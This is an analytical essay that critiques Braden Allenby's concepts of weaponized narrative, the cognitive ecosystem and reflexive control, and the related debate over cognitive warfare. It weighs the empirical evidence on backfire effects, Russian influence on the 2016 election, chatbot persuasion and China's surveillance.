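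The Chinese book is also weak evidence of a national plan, since it gives the opinions of two officers. The passage Allenby quotes lists the Lockerbie bombing, the 1998 attacks on American embassies in Africa and the East Asian financial crisis, none of which was a Chinese operation. In *White Paper on Weaponized Narrative*, Allenby (2017) sensibly warned readers against an American edition subtitled *China's Master Plan to Destroy America*. But that summer, in his *Issues in Science and Technology* essay *The Age of Weaponized Narrative, or, Where Have You Gone, Walter Cronkite?*, he wrote that China "has adopted" unrestricted warfare and had used financial attacks against adversaries, and he named no case. Russia's actions in Ukraine in 2014 and in the American election of 2016 are better evidence for his view than either text.

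### Weaponized narrative

Allenby and Joel Garreau, a law professor at ASU and former *Washington Post* reporter, introduced the term "weaponized narrative" in January 2017 in Defense One's *Weaponized Narrative Is the New Battlespace*. They described it as an attempt to undermine an opponent's "civilization, identity, and will" by generating complexity, confusion and division. Allenby's June 2017 white paper added that the attacker uses disinformation, fake news, social media and other communication technologies to create stories that do this damage.

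The summer essay excluded advertising from weaponized narrative, although propagandists borrow from it, and also excluded stories that a government tells its own people to stay in power. A single story can serve both as weaponized narrative and as domestic propaganda. Russia's talk of "Novorossiya," a supposedly Russian region in southern and eastern Ukraine, helped the invasion of 2014 and also flattered Russians at home.

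Allenby and Garreau set up the Weaponized Narrative Initiative at the Center on the Future of War, a partnership between ASU and the Washington think tank New America. ASU Now (2017) reported that the initiative had research and operations directorates and a team that included former Marine Corps and Air Force officers. Allenby presented its mission at a Washington conference to an audience that included officials from the Defense Department, the CIA and the White House. The initiative's website invited visitors to submit examples of possible attacks, according to text preserved by LittleSis, a database of influential people and organizations. ASU's Threatcasting Lab also held a workshop on the subject and published its findings as *Information Disorder Machines*. Garreau had promised to understand the problem "and then do something about it," but the initiative mostly produced publications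 and discussion. By September 2017, ASU Now's *The dangers of weaponized narratives* (2017) described the initiative's aim as starting a dialogue about how to respond.

### How the mechanism works

Allenby claims that people make sense of the world through stories, mostly without noticing. These stories fail when change and information arrive faster than people can take them in. His examples include a Bedouin teenager newly arrived in Cairo and an older American in the rural South who never went to college. The stories they grew up with no longer explain what is around them. People in this position tend to adopt a simpler story, usually a religious or nationalist one, that gives them a clear identity and a clear enemy.

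People defend the new story fiercely because fear and anger drove them to it. Allenby claims contrary facts tend to strengthen their belief. They come to trust only each other and see newspapers, courts and scientists as outsiders. As more groups separate this way, institutions that need general trust work less well, which adds to the confusion and leads more people to look for simple stories.

An attacker can speed this up with little effort, because it only has to create doubt about existing stories and doesn't need a convincing one of its own. Allenby compares this with the "Big Lie" of Hitler and Stalin, who needed censors and large security forces to keep other information out. Once a group distrusts all outsiders, its members reject outside information on their own.

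The first step in this chain has the least support. Allenby cites an estimate that Facebook users shared nearly 2.5 million items every minute in 2014. But nobody reads all of Facebook, and people had more books and newspapers than they could read long before it existed. He concedes that today's divisions may be no worse than those before the Civil War or during the 1960s, when Americans had much less information. The rest of the chain is plausible but was only a sketch in 2017. *Weaponized narratives* (Wood, 2026) found that scholars still lacked an integrated psychological account of how such stories work, and proposed a four-stage model to supply one.

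### Ukraine, elections and the charge of old propaganda

Allenby distinguishes tactical from strategic uses of weaponized narrative. A tactical campaign weakens an opponent in a particular conflict, as Russia's did when it invaded Ukraine in 2014. A strategic campaign tries to weaken a powerful opponent over many years until it can no longer interfere with the attacker's plans. His example is Russian interference in American and European elections. He also calls individual tools "tactics", even when they serve a strategic campaign. These tools include the timed release of stolen emails and troll farms, whose staff post online under false identities.

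Ukraine now looks like a weaker example of weaponized narrative than it did in 2017. Allenby and Garreau wrote that weaponized narrative, done well, "limits or even eliminates the need for armed force," but Russia sent an army into Ukraine in February 2022. The people of Kharkiv, a largely Russian-speaking city in the part of the country that Allenby had described as culturally inclined toward Russia, fought back despite eight years of stories about Novorossiya.

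Allenby acknowledges that much of this resembles older propaganda, such as British posters from the First World War about Germans bayoneting Belgian babies, and he told ASU Now that the strategy was not new. But he argues that several changes together distinguish it from earlier propaganda. Psychologists and behavioral economists know more about how to steer people. Anyone can broadcast on social media, and networks of automated accounts can spread a false story faster than its target can reply. People on both left and right accept only the science that suits them. He thinks these trends are irreversible and most dangerous for the United States, which its founders built on Enlightenment ideas about reason and the informed citizen.

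Some of these differences are real, especially speed and cost, but they show only that attacks have become easier. Allenby needs to show that they have also become more effective. He cites white supremacists in Charlottesville, Virginia, who chanted "Russia is our friend!" in May 2017, as a measure of Russia's success. But they may have liked Russia because its government already shared their hostility to liberal democracy, in which case Russian messages need not have changed anyone's mind.

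The US military took up the term. In *Weaponized Narrative*, a master's thesis at the Air Force's Air University, Calvin Peterson (2018), a fighter pilot writing in his own name, recommended it to planners but rewrote Allenby's definition. He objected that its list of current technologies would soon be outdated and that it split the method of attack between two parts of the sentence. In his version, the attacker tells stories that stir up political and social divisions in order to undermine an opponent's institutions, identities or will. This is clearer, but it leaves out technology, which was Allenby's main reason for calling weaponized narrative new. Peterson's definition therefore also fits the story the Soviet Union spread in the 1980s that American scientists had created AIDS.

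Peterson thought the term useful because it makes analysts ask what an adversary intends, though he admitted that intent is hard to establish. He also complained that people apply "weaponized" to everything from fake news to federal funding, until the word no longer alarms anyone.

Allenby's cases include two Facebook pages run by Russian staff, Heart of Texas and United Muslims of America. In May 2016 the staff used the pages to call opposing demonstrations outside the same Islamic center in Houston, and real Texans turned up on each side. The quarrel over Islam in Texas predated the Russian campaign. Allenby writes that troll factories "generally don't create" the tensions they inflame. In his view, Ukraine was split before 2014, and the United States had lost much of its unity and trust before 2016.

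### Do challenged beliefs grow stronger?

When Allenby wrote that challenged beliefs grow stronger, many psychologists would have agreed. They called this the backfire effect. The 2017 paper *Nudges in a post-truth world* describes the best-known experiment on it. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave people mock news articles that quoted President Bush implying that Saddam Hussein had possessed weapons of mass destruction. Some readers also saw a correction from the official report that found no such weapons. Conservatives who read the correction believed in the weapons more strongly than those who did not.

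Nyhan and Reifler collected that result in 2005. When they tried again in 2006, conservatives accepted the correction, according to *Processing political misinformation*. That paper also reports two further experiments with political claims, neither of which produced a backfire. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020), in *Searching for the backfire effect*, reviewed the research and concluded that the effect was not robust. Sippitt (2019), in *Our "backfire effect" research review*, reported that the British fact-checking charity Full Fact had also found such effects to be rare.

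One later result comes closer to Allenby's closed communities. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, ran three experiments with 1,156 people. Participants read invented news reports, such as one about a footballer left out of a match. Some also read a denial that a failed drug test was the reason, although nobody had told them it was. These denials did not backfire, immediately or a week later. When the researchers chose stories that would make readers distrust the denial, the evidence for backfire was mixed. This is only weak evidence about politics, because few people have strong feelings about an invented footballer, but it suggests distrust of the speaker may matter.

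Allenby's claim is therefore too strong, though people do resist correction in weaker ways. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* describes how they avoid unwelcome information and give it less weight when they see it. The experiments also test single facts, and a person can accept that Iraq had no such weapons and still believe the story that made the war seem right. Whether corrections strengthen false beliefs matters for defense, because if they did, newspapers would do harm by printing corrections, and Allenby's own advice to support good journalism would make little sense.

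### Did Russian accounts change votes in 2016?

The January 2017 article treated the American election as a clear case of weaponized narrative. By June, Allenby wrote more cautiously that Russian intervention "may have" tipped it. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) tested one part of the claim in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. The Internet Research Agency was the Russian troll farm whose staff posed as Americans.

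The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users three times between April and October 2016 and asked them after the election how they had voted. The researchers then collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these users followed and used Twitter's lists to identify those from Russian accounts. They could compare each person's views before and after the campaign with the number of Russian posts in their feed.

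They estimate that 32 million Americans may have had at least one such post in their feeds. But 1 percent of respondents accounted for 70 percent of exposure, and 10 percent accounted for 98 percent. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, against 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans, most of whom already supported Donald Trump, received roughly nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did.

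Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's opinions, their sense of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes. Their central estimate was that exposure lowered Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. They compare this with his 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, which they call his closest win. But he won Michigan by only about 0.2 points, so the interval alone cannot rule out an effect large enough to matter there. The stronger evidence that exposure had little effect is that the posts mainly reached people who needed little persuading.

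The study has other limits. Exposure to the posts was not randomly assigned, and the researchers could not tell which posts people read. Any estimate for the most exposed one percent of the sample rests on about 15 people. The study covers only Twitter, and it leaves out the theft and release of Democratic emails, which Allenby includes in his list of tactics and which newspapers and television reported for weeks.

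Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked. This fits Allenby's definition well, since doubt about elections weakens an institution whether or not any votes changed. The suggestion is also awkward for him and Garreau, because their article adds to that doubt by raising the prospect of a foreign power controlling an American election.

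### Defending a society, and attacking one

If Russia only uses existing divisions, closing its accounts will leave those divisions for a domestic politician or another country to use. Allenby's white paper therefore recommends defenses on three time scales. In the short term, he wants better protection against cyberattacks and public reports on which domestic movements foreign bots are promoting. In the medium term, governments should address the economic, racial and religious tensions that attackers exploit, and support mainstream media. In the long term, Americans should study the new weapons as patiently as strategists once studied nuclear ones, restore the appeal of the American Dream and build institutions suited to a new age. The summer essay adds that states, cities and private firms are better placed to begin than a national government in poor shape.

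In another set of slides, Allenby (2018) explained why he expected American institutions to struggle. The Constitution separates soldiers from civilians, and custom separates government from business, but an attack of this kind involves all of them. Checks and balances slow the response further, which is another example of the pacing problem. He also called freedom of speech "obsolete" in today's information environment. That remark is hard to reconcile with the rest of his advice, because a government with the power to suppress divisive stories could use it against its critics, and people who already distrust the state would have a new reason to distrust it.

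Allenby also proposed deterring Russia by threatening to subsidize American fracking, which would lower the price of oil and hurt a country that depends on oil exports. But the price had already fallen from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in early 2016, and Russia still interfered in the election. A threat might have worked where the slump did not, because Russia could have averted it by behaving better, but Allenby does not discuss how American officials would turn a subsidy on and off. He also suggested supporting comics that ridicule Vladimir Putin, who depends on a strongman image in Russia. But he proposed publishing them in Eastern Europe and the Balkans, where few of the Russians who admire that image would see them.

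Allenby and Garreau ended the January article by urging Americans to defend themselves against weaponized narrative "and to put it to our own uses." The initiative's website likewise invited ideas on how it "can be utilized." Allenby defines weaponized narrative as an attempt to confuse and divide another society, so these statements cannot be read as calls for a better national story. By June he had doubts. Russians already live among so many competing falsehoods, he wrote, that more would do little damage, and an American contribution would only help spread the idea that facts do not matter.

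Democracies have a stronger reason to refrain. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US military secretly used fake social media accounts to turn Filipinos against China's Sinovac vaccine, as Reuters revealed in 2024. The Philippines is an American ally, and it had few other vaccines at the time. The posts gave Filipinos who believed them a reason to stay unvaccinated. Those who later learned the source also had a reason to distrust the next American health message, even a true one.

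## AI, the cognitive ecosystem and cognitive warfare

Allenby's work on weaponized narrative is about people who use stories to do harm. In 2021 he turned to the technology that carries those stories, which he sees as part of a larger "cognitive ecosystem," the global network of people, institutions, data, sensors and AI that together perform the functions of thought. He set out the idea in *World Wide Weird*, an essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*. An earlier version appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as *5G, AI, and big data* (Allenby, 2019), under the name "cognitive infrastructure." He argued there that infrastructure does an obvious job, such as a road carrying traffic, and also makes other technologies possible.

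### How a ship finds its position

Allenby takes his best example from Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive anthropologist who watched navigators at work on a US Navy ship in the 1980s, before GPS. Near land, the crew followed a routine to find their position. Sailors on each side of the ship sighted landmarks through an instrument and read off the bearings. A recorder wrote these in a log, and a plotter drew each one as a line on the chart. The lines crossed at the ship's position, so the plotter could find it without looking at the landmarks. The plotter also relied on surveyors who had measured the coast years before to make the chart. Allenby calls charts, instruments and standard procedures "congealed cognition," meaning thought that people have stored in objects and habits.

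To extend this to the whole world, Allenby defines cognition by its functions, which include perception, learning, reasoning, decision-making, memory and communication. A human brain doesn't have to perform them. A network of phones, servers and people that performs these functions counts as cognitive, whether or not it is conscious.

He divides the ecosystem into three domains, which he admits overlap. The data economy gathers, refines and sells data from connected devices, payment systems, social media and face-recognition cameras. Cognitive infrastructure performs the functions of thought, with sensors for perception, AI for finding patterns and servers for memory. Institutions and services include companies such as Facebook and Tencent, and the psychology, behavioral economics and neuroscience that explain how people make decisions.

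Allenby relies heavily on the size of this network. In the essay, he writes that between 25 and 50 billion objects were online in 2020 and that they contained about a billion sensors, which would leave nearly all of them without one. His undated short version for ASU College of Law gives a trillion sensors, though he warns there that such figures are approximate. No number of sensors would show that the parts think together. The navigators produced one answer, which they could check by looking at the shore. The global network has no such answer to produce, because the banks, armies and teenagers who use it want different things. The word "cognitive" therefore fits many of its parts better than the whole.

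### Jet engines and driverless cars

Sensors in General Electric (GE) jet engines send data on temperature, vibration and flight conditions to machine-learning software that predicts faults. According to the essay, the airline Emirates used the system to cut unscheduled maintenance by half and keep engines on the wing 20 percent longer. Allenby calls the system bounded because one company controls it, its purpose is clear, and GE and its customers know fairly precisely what it costs and what they gain.

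Driverless cars also send data to a central system so that all of them improve, but they share the road with children on bicycles, and their makers must deal with insurers, regulators and a public whose expectations keep changing. Allenby thinks the wider results are unknowable. His open questions include whether the cars will cause mass unemployment, the end of suburbs or the collapse of car insurance, and whether they will be safer.

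The last of these now has at least a partial answer. Waymo carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, and in 2025 its own researchers, Kusano and colleagues, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human crash rates in the same places. They found about 85 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury. Nobody has answered the question about suburbs, so Allenby is right that the social effects are harder to foresee. But researchers can still measure some effects of an open-ended system.

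In this account, people still supply motives, goals and ethics and supervise the training of AI, while machines take over more of the memory, calculation and communication. But people choose their goals based on their own situation, as the navigators did, and a choice that makes sense locally may do damage elsewhere.

Allenby applies this to military AI in the ASU College of Law piece. The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, had proposed that technical experts should be able to understand what a military AI system is doing and how. Allenby thinks this may be feasible for a bounded system but is probably "doomed from the start" for one that draws on the whole ecosystem, where some processes may be beyond what any one person can understand. He may be right about the difficulty, but an army could also treat it as a reason to use only bounded systems when lives depend on the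 result.

His later work with Mikhail Chester, an ASU engineer, applies the concept to roads, water and power. *Infrastructure and the cognitive ecosystem* (Chester and Allenby, 2023) uses Google Maps as an example. A city's transport agency monitors traffic through road sensors and a limited number of cameras, while Google uses data from millions of phones and directs drivers according to its own objectives. The agency still owns the road but has lost some control over how people use it. This example is clearer than most in the 2021 essay because it identifies who gained power, who lost it and which data caused the shift.

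Elsewhere the concept is broad enough to risk explaining too much. It covers refrigerators, venture capitalists, neuroscience and the Chinese state, and Allenby says that human thought has never been outside it. He uses the Reformation, Russian trolls and a well-maintained engine as examples, and it is hard to think of an event that would count against the theory. The contrast between GE and driverless cars is more useful because, before relying on a forecast, a government can check how many independent parties can change the outcome.

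### Reflexive control

The concept becomes a theory of conflict through reflexive control, a Soviet theory of shaping what people believe so that they freely choose what the manipulator wants. Suppose a general wants the enemy to defend the northern road, so he lets a false map fall into enemy hands. The enemy commander reasons correctly from the map and chooses to send his troops north. Allenby writes that in the 1970s the Soviet Union hoped to steer American activists this way but found it hard with the technology of the time.

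He thinks several changes have since made it practical. Networks reach almost everyone, and machines at every scale can now do some of the work of perceiving, remembering and deciding. Researchers know much more about how people make decisions, and governments and companies compete to use that knowledge. In the essay, he writes that Russia "appears to have" gained reflexive control of at least some American voters in 2016, and that human identity and behavior are becoming "battle spaces."

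The Twitter study by Eady and colleagues gives little support to the claim about 2016. The opposing demonstrations in Houston are a closer example of reflexive control, because people turned up as the Russian staff wanted.

Behavioral science is also less powerful than Allenby implies. *RCTs to Scale* (2022), by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, compared published experiments on "nudges," small changes in how a choice is presented, with 126 trials that two American nudge units ran on 23 million people. The published nudges raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials. An effect of that size can be worth having when it costs almost nothing, but it does not let anyone decide in advance what a person will do.

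### Social credit and privacy law

Allenby's main example of a state using the ecosystem well is China's social credit system, which the government authorized in 2014. He describes it as combining data on everything from jaywalking to unpaid debts into "a single numerical score" that controls whether a person can board a train, get a loan or go to college. He argues that this solves an old problem for authoritarian governments, which struggle to know what people are doing and thinking before discontent becomes a threat. The East German secret police needed 90,000 employees and 170,000 collaborators to watch about 16 million people. Allenby thinks social credit could monitor people far more cheaply, though he concedes that China might design it badly.

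China has no single national social credit score. Vincent Brussee of the Berlin think tank MERICS explained in *China's Social Credit Score* (2022) that the system is a patchwork of records and blacklists, much of it aimed at companies that break regulations. The courts do bar people who ignore judgments against them from planes and high-speed trains, so that part of Allenby's description is close to the truth. Some cities, such as Rongcheng, have run local schemes that give residents points. Allenby's remark about dating sites probably comes from Sesame Credit, a private score that customers of the payment company Ant could choose to display.

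Evidence on face recognition better supports his broader claim about stability. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched Chinese government contracts for face recognition with records of protest. Local unrest led officials to buy more of the technology, and the purchases reduced later unrest.

Even so, surveillance has not given the government reliable warning of discontent. During the pandemic, people in China needed a green code on their phones to travel or enter buildings. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou caused a national scandal by turning bank depositors' codes red to stop them protesting about frozen savings. That November, crowds in many cities protested against the Covid rules anyway, and within two weeks the government had dropped most of the rules.

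Allenby also claims that the main global effect of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, is to deprive Western AI of data, which gives China "a significant advantage." *AI-tocracy* gives him some support, because the Chinese firms that won government contracts went on to produce more new software, including for commercial customers. But a chatbot learns mostly from text, and the GDPR did not stop American companies from collecting enormous amounts of it. China also adopted its own personal data law in August 2021, a few months after the essay appeared, although that law restrains companies much more than the state.

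In 2021, Allenby wrote that the Chinese were using the new technology well and that Americans and the West so far were not. As of late 2026, American companies have the strongest public models. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), put Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable Chinese model, about three months behind them. The privacy law has evidently not given China the lead in general AI. This does not settle whether China uses AI better politically, because a government can run an effective surveillance system on years-old software, and a country with the best models can still be badly divided.

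### Can AI steer people?

Chatbots are a better test of Allenby's claim about AI than the Russian posts of 2016, because they can answer each person's objections. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 AI models. When the researchers combined the techniques that worked best, a conversation moved people's views by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. Over a third of a conversation's effect remained a month later. The most persuasive models gave people a great deal of information, and more of it was false than with less persuasive models.

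Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, but tailoring its arguments to the individual added less than one point. The small gain from tailoring fits poorly with Allenby's theory, which heavily emphasizes the data that companies and governments hold about each person.

Voters seem harder to move on candidates they know well. Before the 2024 American election, Hause Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 people talk to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections, the models moved opposing voters about 10 points.

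These effects could matter in a close election, but they fall well short of reflexive control, in which the manipulator knows what the target will do. The participants had also agreed to talk, which a hostile government cannot count on. Zhongren Chen and colleagues took this into account in a 2025 study with 10,417 participants. They found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign advertisements once people had seen either. They estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning, though campaigns could expand the ordinary methods much more easily.

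Real campaigns have mostly used AI to produce material. On October 8, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence operation (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, October 2026). The Russians ran a front research center in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for, and used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them. The Iranians invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

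AI made the text easy to produce in both cases, but the operators still needed a source that readers would trust, so they borrowed the credibility of a research center and of working news outlets. This fits Allenby's view that people, institutions and machines act together better than his view that reflexive control has become practical. Official denials and published articles show that the material spread, but not that anyone made a different decision because of it.

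### The dispute over "cognitive warfare"

Military writers now often call this kind of attack cognitive warfare, a disputed term for hostile action meant to change how people perceive, think and decide. Allenby does not use the term in *World Wide Weird*. NATO approved a Cognitive Warfare Concept in 2025, according to Small Wars Journal. The US defense authorization act for 2026 required the Pentagon to define the term and explain how it differs from psychological operations and information warfare.

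Rushing, Hersch and Xu (2026) concede in *Cognitive Warfare* that the term is "inconsistently defined and difficult to evaluate." Bonnie Rushing, an Air Force sergeant, and the computer scientist Shouhuai Xu offered an answer to Congress in Small Wars Journal's *Defining Cognitive Warfare* (2026). They define cognitive warfare as a sustained contest over human decision-making in which both sides keep adapting. It targets the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Unlike a psychological operation, which tries to change attitudes, a cognitive attack can succeed without changing anyone's mind, for example by flooding a headquarters with so many conflicting reports that its commander hesitates. The attacker may spend years wearing down trust and then exploit the damage within hours during a crisis.

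This is a real distinction, and it suggests measuring how long decisions take and how often leaders reverse them, whereas most studies count views and shares. But Rushing and Xu do not keep to it when discussing Taiwan. They report that its security bureau found over 45,000 fake accounts in 2025, up from 28,216 the year before, and 2.3 million pieces of disinformation. These counts do not show that any decision in Taiwan became slower or worse. Another Small Wars Journal article holds that in cognitive warfare "the message is the munition," which is close to the view Rushing and Xu reject.

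James Giordano, who writes on neuroscience and security for the National Defense University, sees a larger change. Giordano (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare and the Changing Character of Engagement*, describes "a decisive shift in engagement" that goes beyond psychological operations by making human cognition both the terrain and the objective of conflict. But Giordano and Schmidle (2026) begin *Cognitive Warfare and the Brain-as-Battlespace* by saying that diplomacy, sanctions, military force and information operations all try to affect behavior. If so, trying to change behavior is not new, and the case for the term "cognitive warfare" has to rest on neuroscience and AI providing much better means of doing it.

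Cole Livieratos, an Army officer, thinks the argument over whether cognitive warfare is new is mostly a distraction. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Is Cognitive Warfare Dead on Arrival?* (2026), he argues that the new label hides the reasons earlier influence programs failed. One reason is that their effects are hard to measure. Even an observer inside an enemy headquarters could not say whether a commander hesitated because of an American operation, a quarrel among his staff or bad weather. Another is that Americans dislike the work. In a 2002 poll, 74 percent disapproved of their government spreading false stories, a larger share than the 53 percent who opposed torturing suspected terrorists in polls from the same period. Programs that voters dislike and that cannot be shown to work are easy to cut, and Congress reduced the military's information operations budget by 74 percent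 between 2009 and 2015. No part of the armed forces has a strong interest in defending these programs either.

Livieratos concludes only that nobody will be able to measure influence precisely, not that influence never works. His criticism also applies to Allenby, who attributes the weak results of Soviet reflexive control to the limits of the technology. Even with better technology, it is hard to know why someone made a decision, and an operator who cannot tell what worked will struggle to improve.

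### Adaptable institutions and concentrated power

Allenby doubts that older laws can manage the cognitive ecosystem. In the ASU College of Law piece, he says a government could not have regulated Standard Oil with the rules for a local coal supplier. He calls attempts to apply antitrust law to the new infrastructure a category mistake. The comparison is badly chosen, because the US government broke up Standard Oil in 1911 under an 1890 antitrust law. That law was fairly new and general, and applying it did not require understanding everything that oil would do to society.

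In the essay, he proposes continuing to respond incrementally to immediate problems while helping people and institutions become more agile and adaptable. This follows from his belief that nobody can predict how the system will develop, and it seems sensible but incomplete. Chester and Allenby give more specific advice for the agencies that run roads, water and power, which should scan for technologies that could upset their plans, share decisions with other organizations and design departments that can reorganize easily. Universities should regularly review what each engineering course needs to keep, add or drop. None of these proposals covers what a legislature should do when a company with better data has already taken over part of a public service.

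In *Cognitive Ecosystems* (2021), a reply published in Issues in Science and Technology, a research professor at Carnegie Mellon University discusses power. The professor argues that people mostly controlled older cognitive systems locally, as Micronesian navigators did with their knowledge of the sea, while large-scale technology concentrates data and decisions in the Communist Party in China and in companies elsewhere. The professor cites the loss of local newspapers as an example of how communities lose the ability to think for themselves, and warns that the United States could end up much like China, with "unconscious subjugation" in place of fear.

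Allenby worries more about whether the United States can adapt fast enough to compete, an aim that can conflict with the reply's aim of limiting concentrated power. A country that pooled all its citizens' data might train better systems, but it would also concentrate power. Allenby dismisses antitrust law because it will not stop social media from fragmenting society. That may be true, but the reply's concern is how much power a few companies hold, which antitrust law was written to limit.
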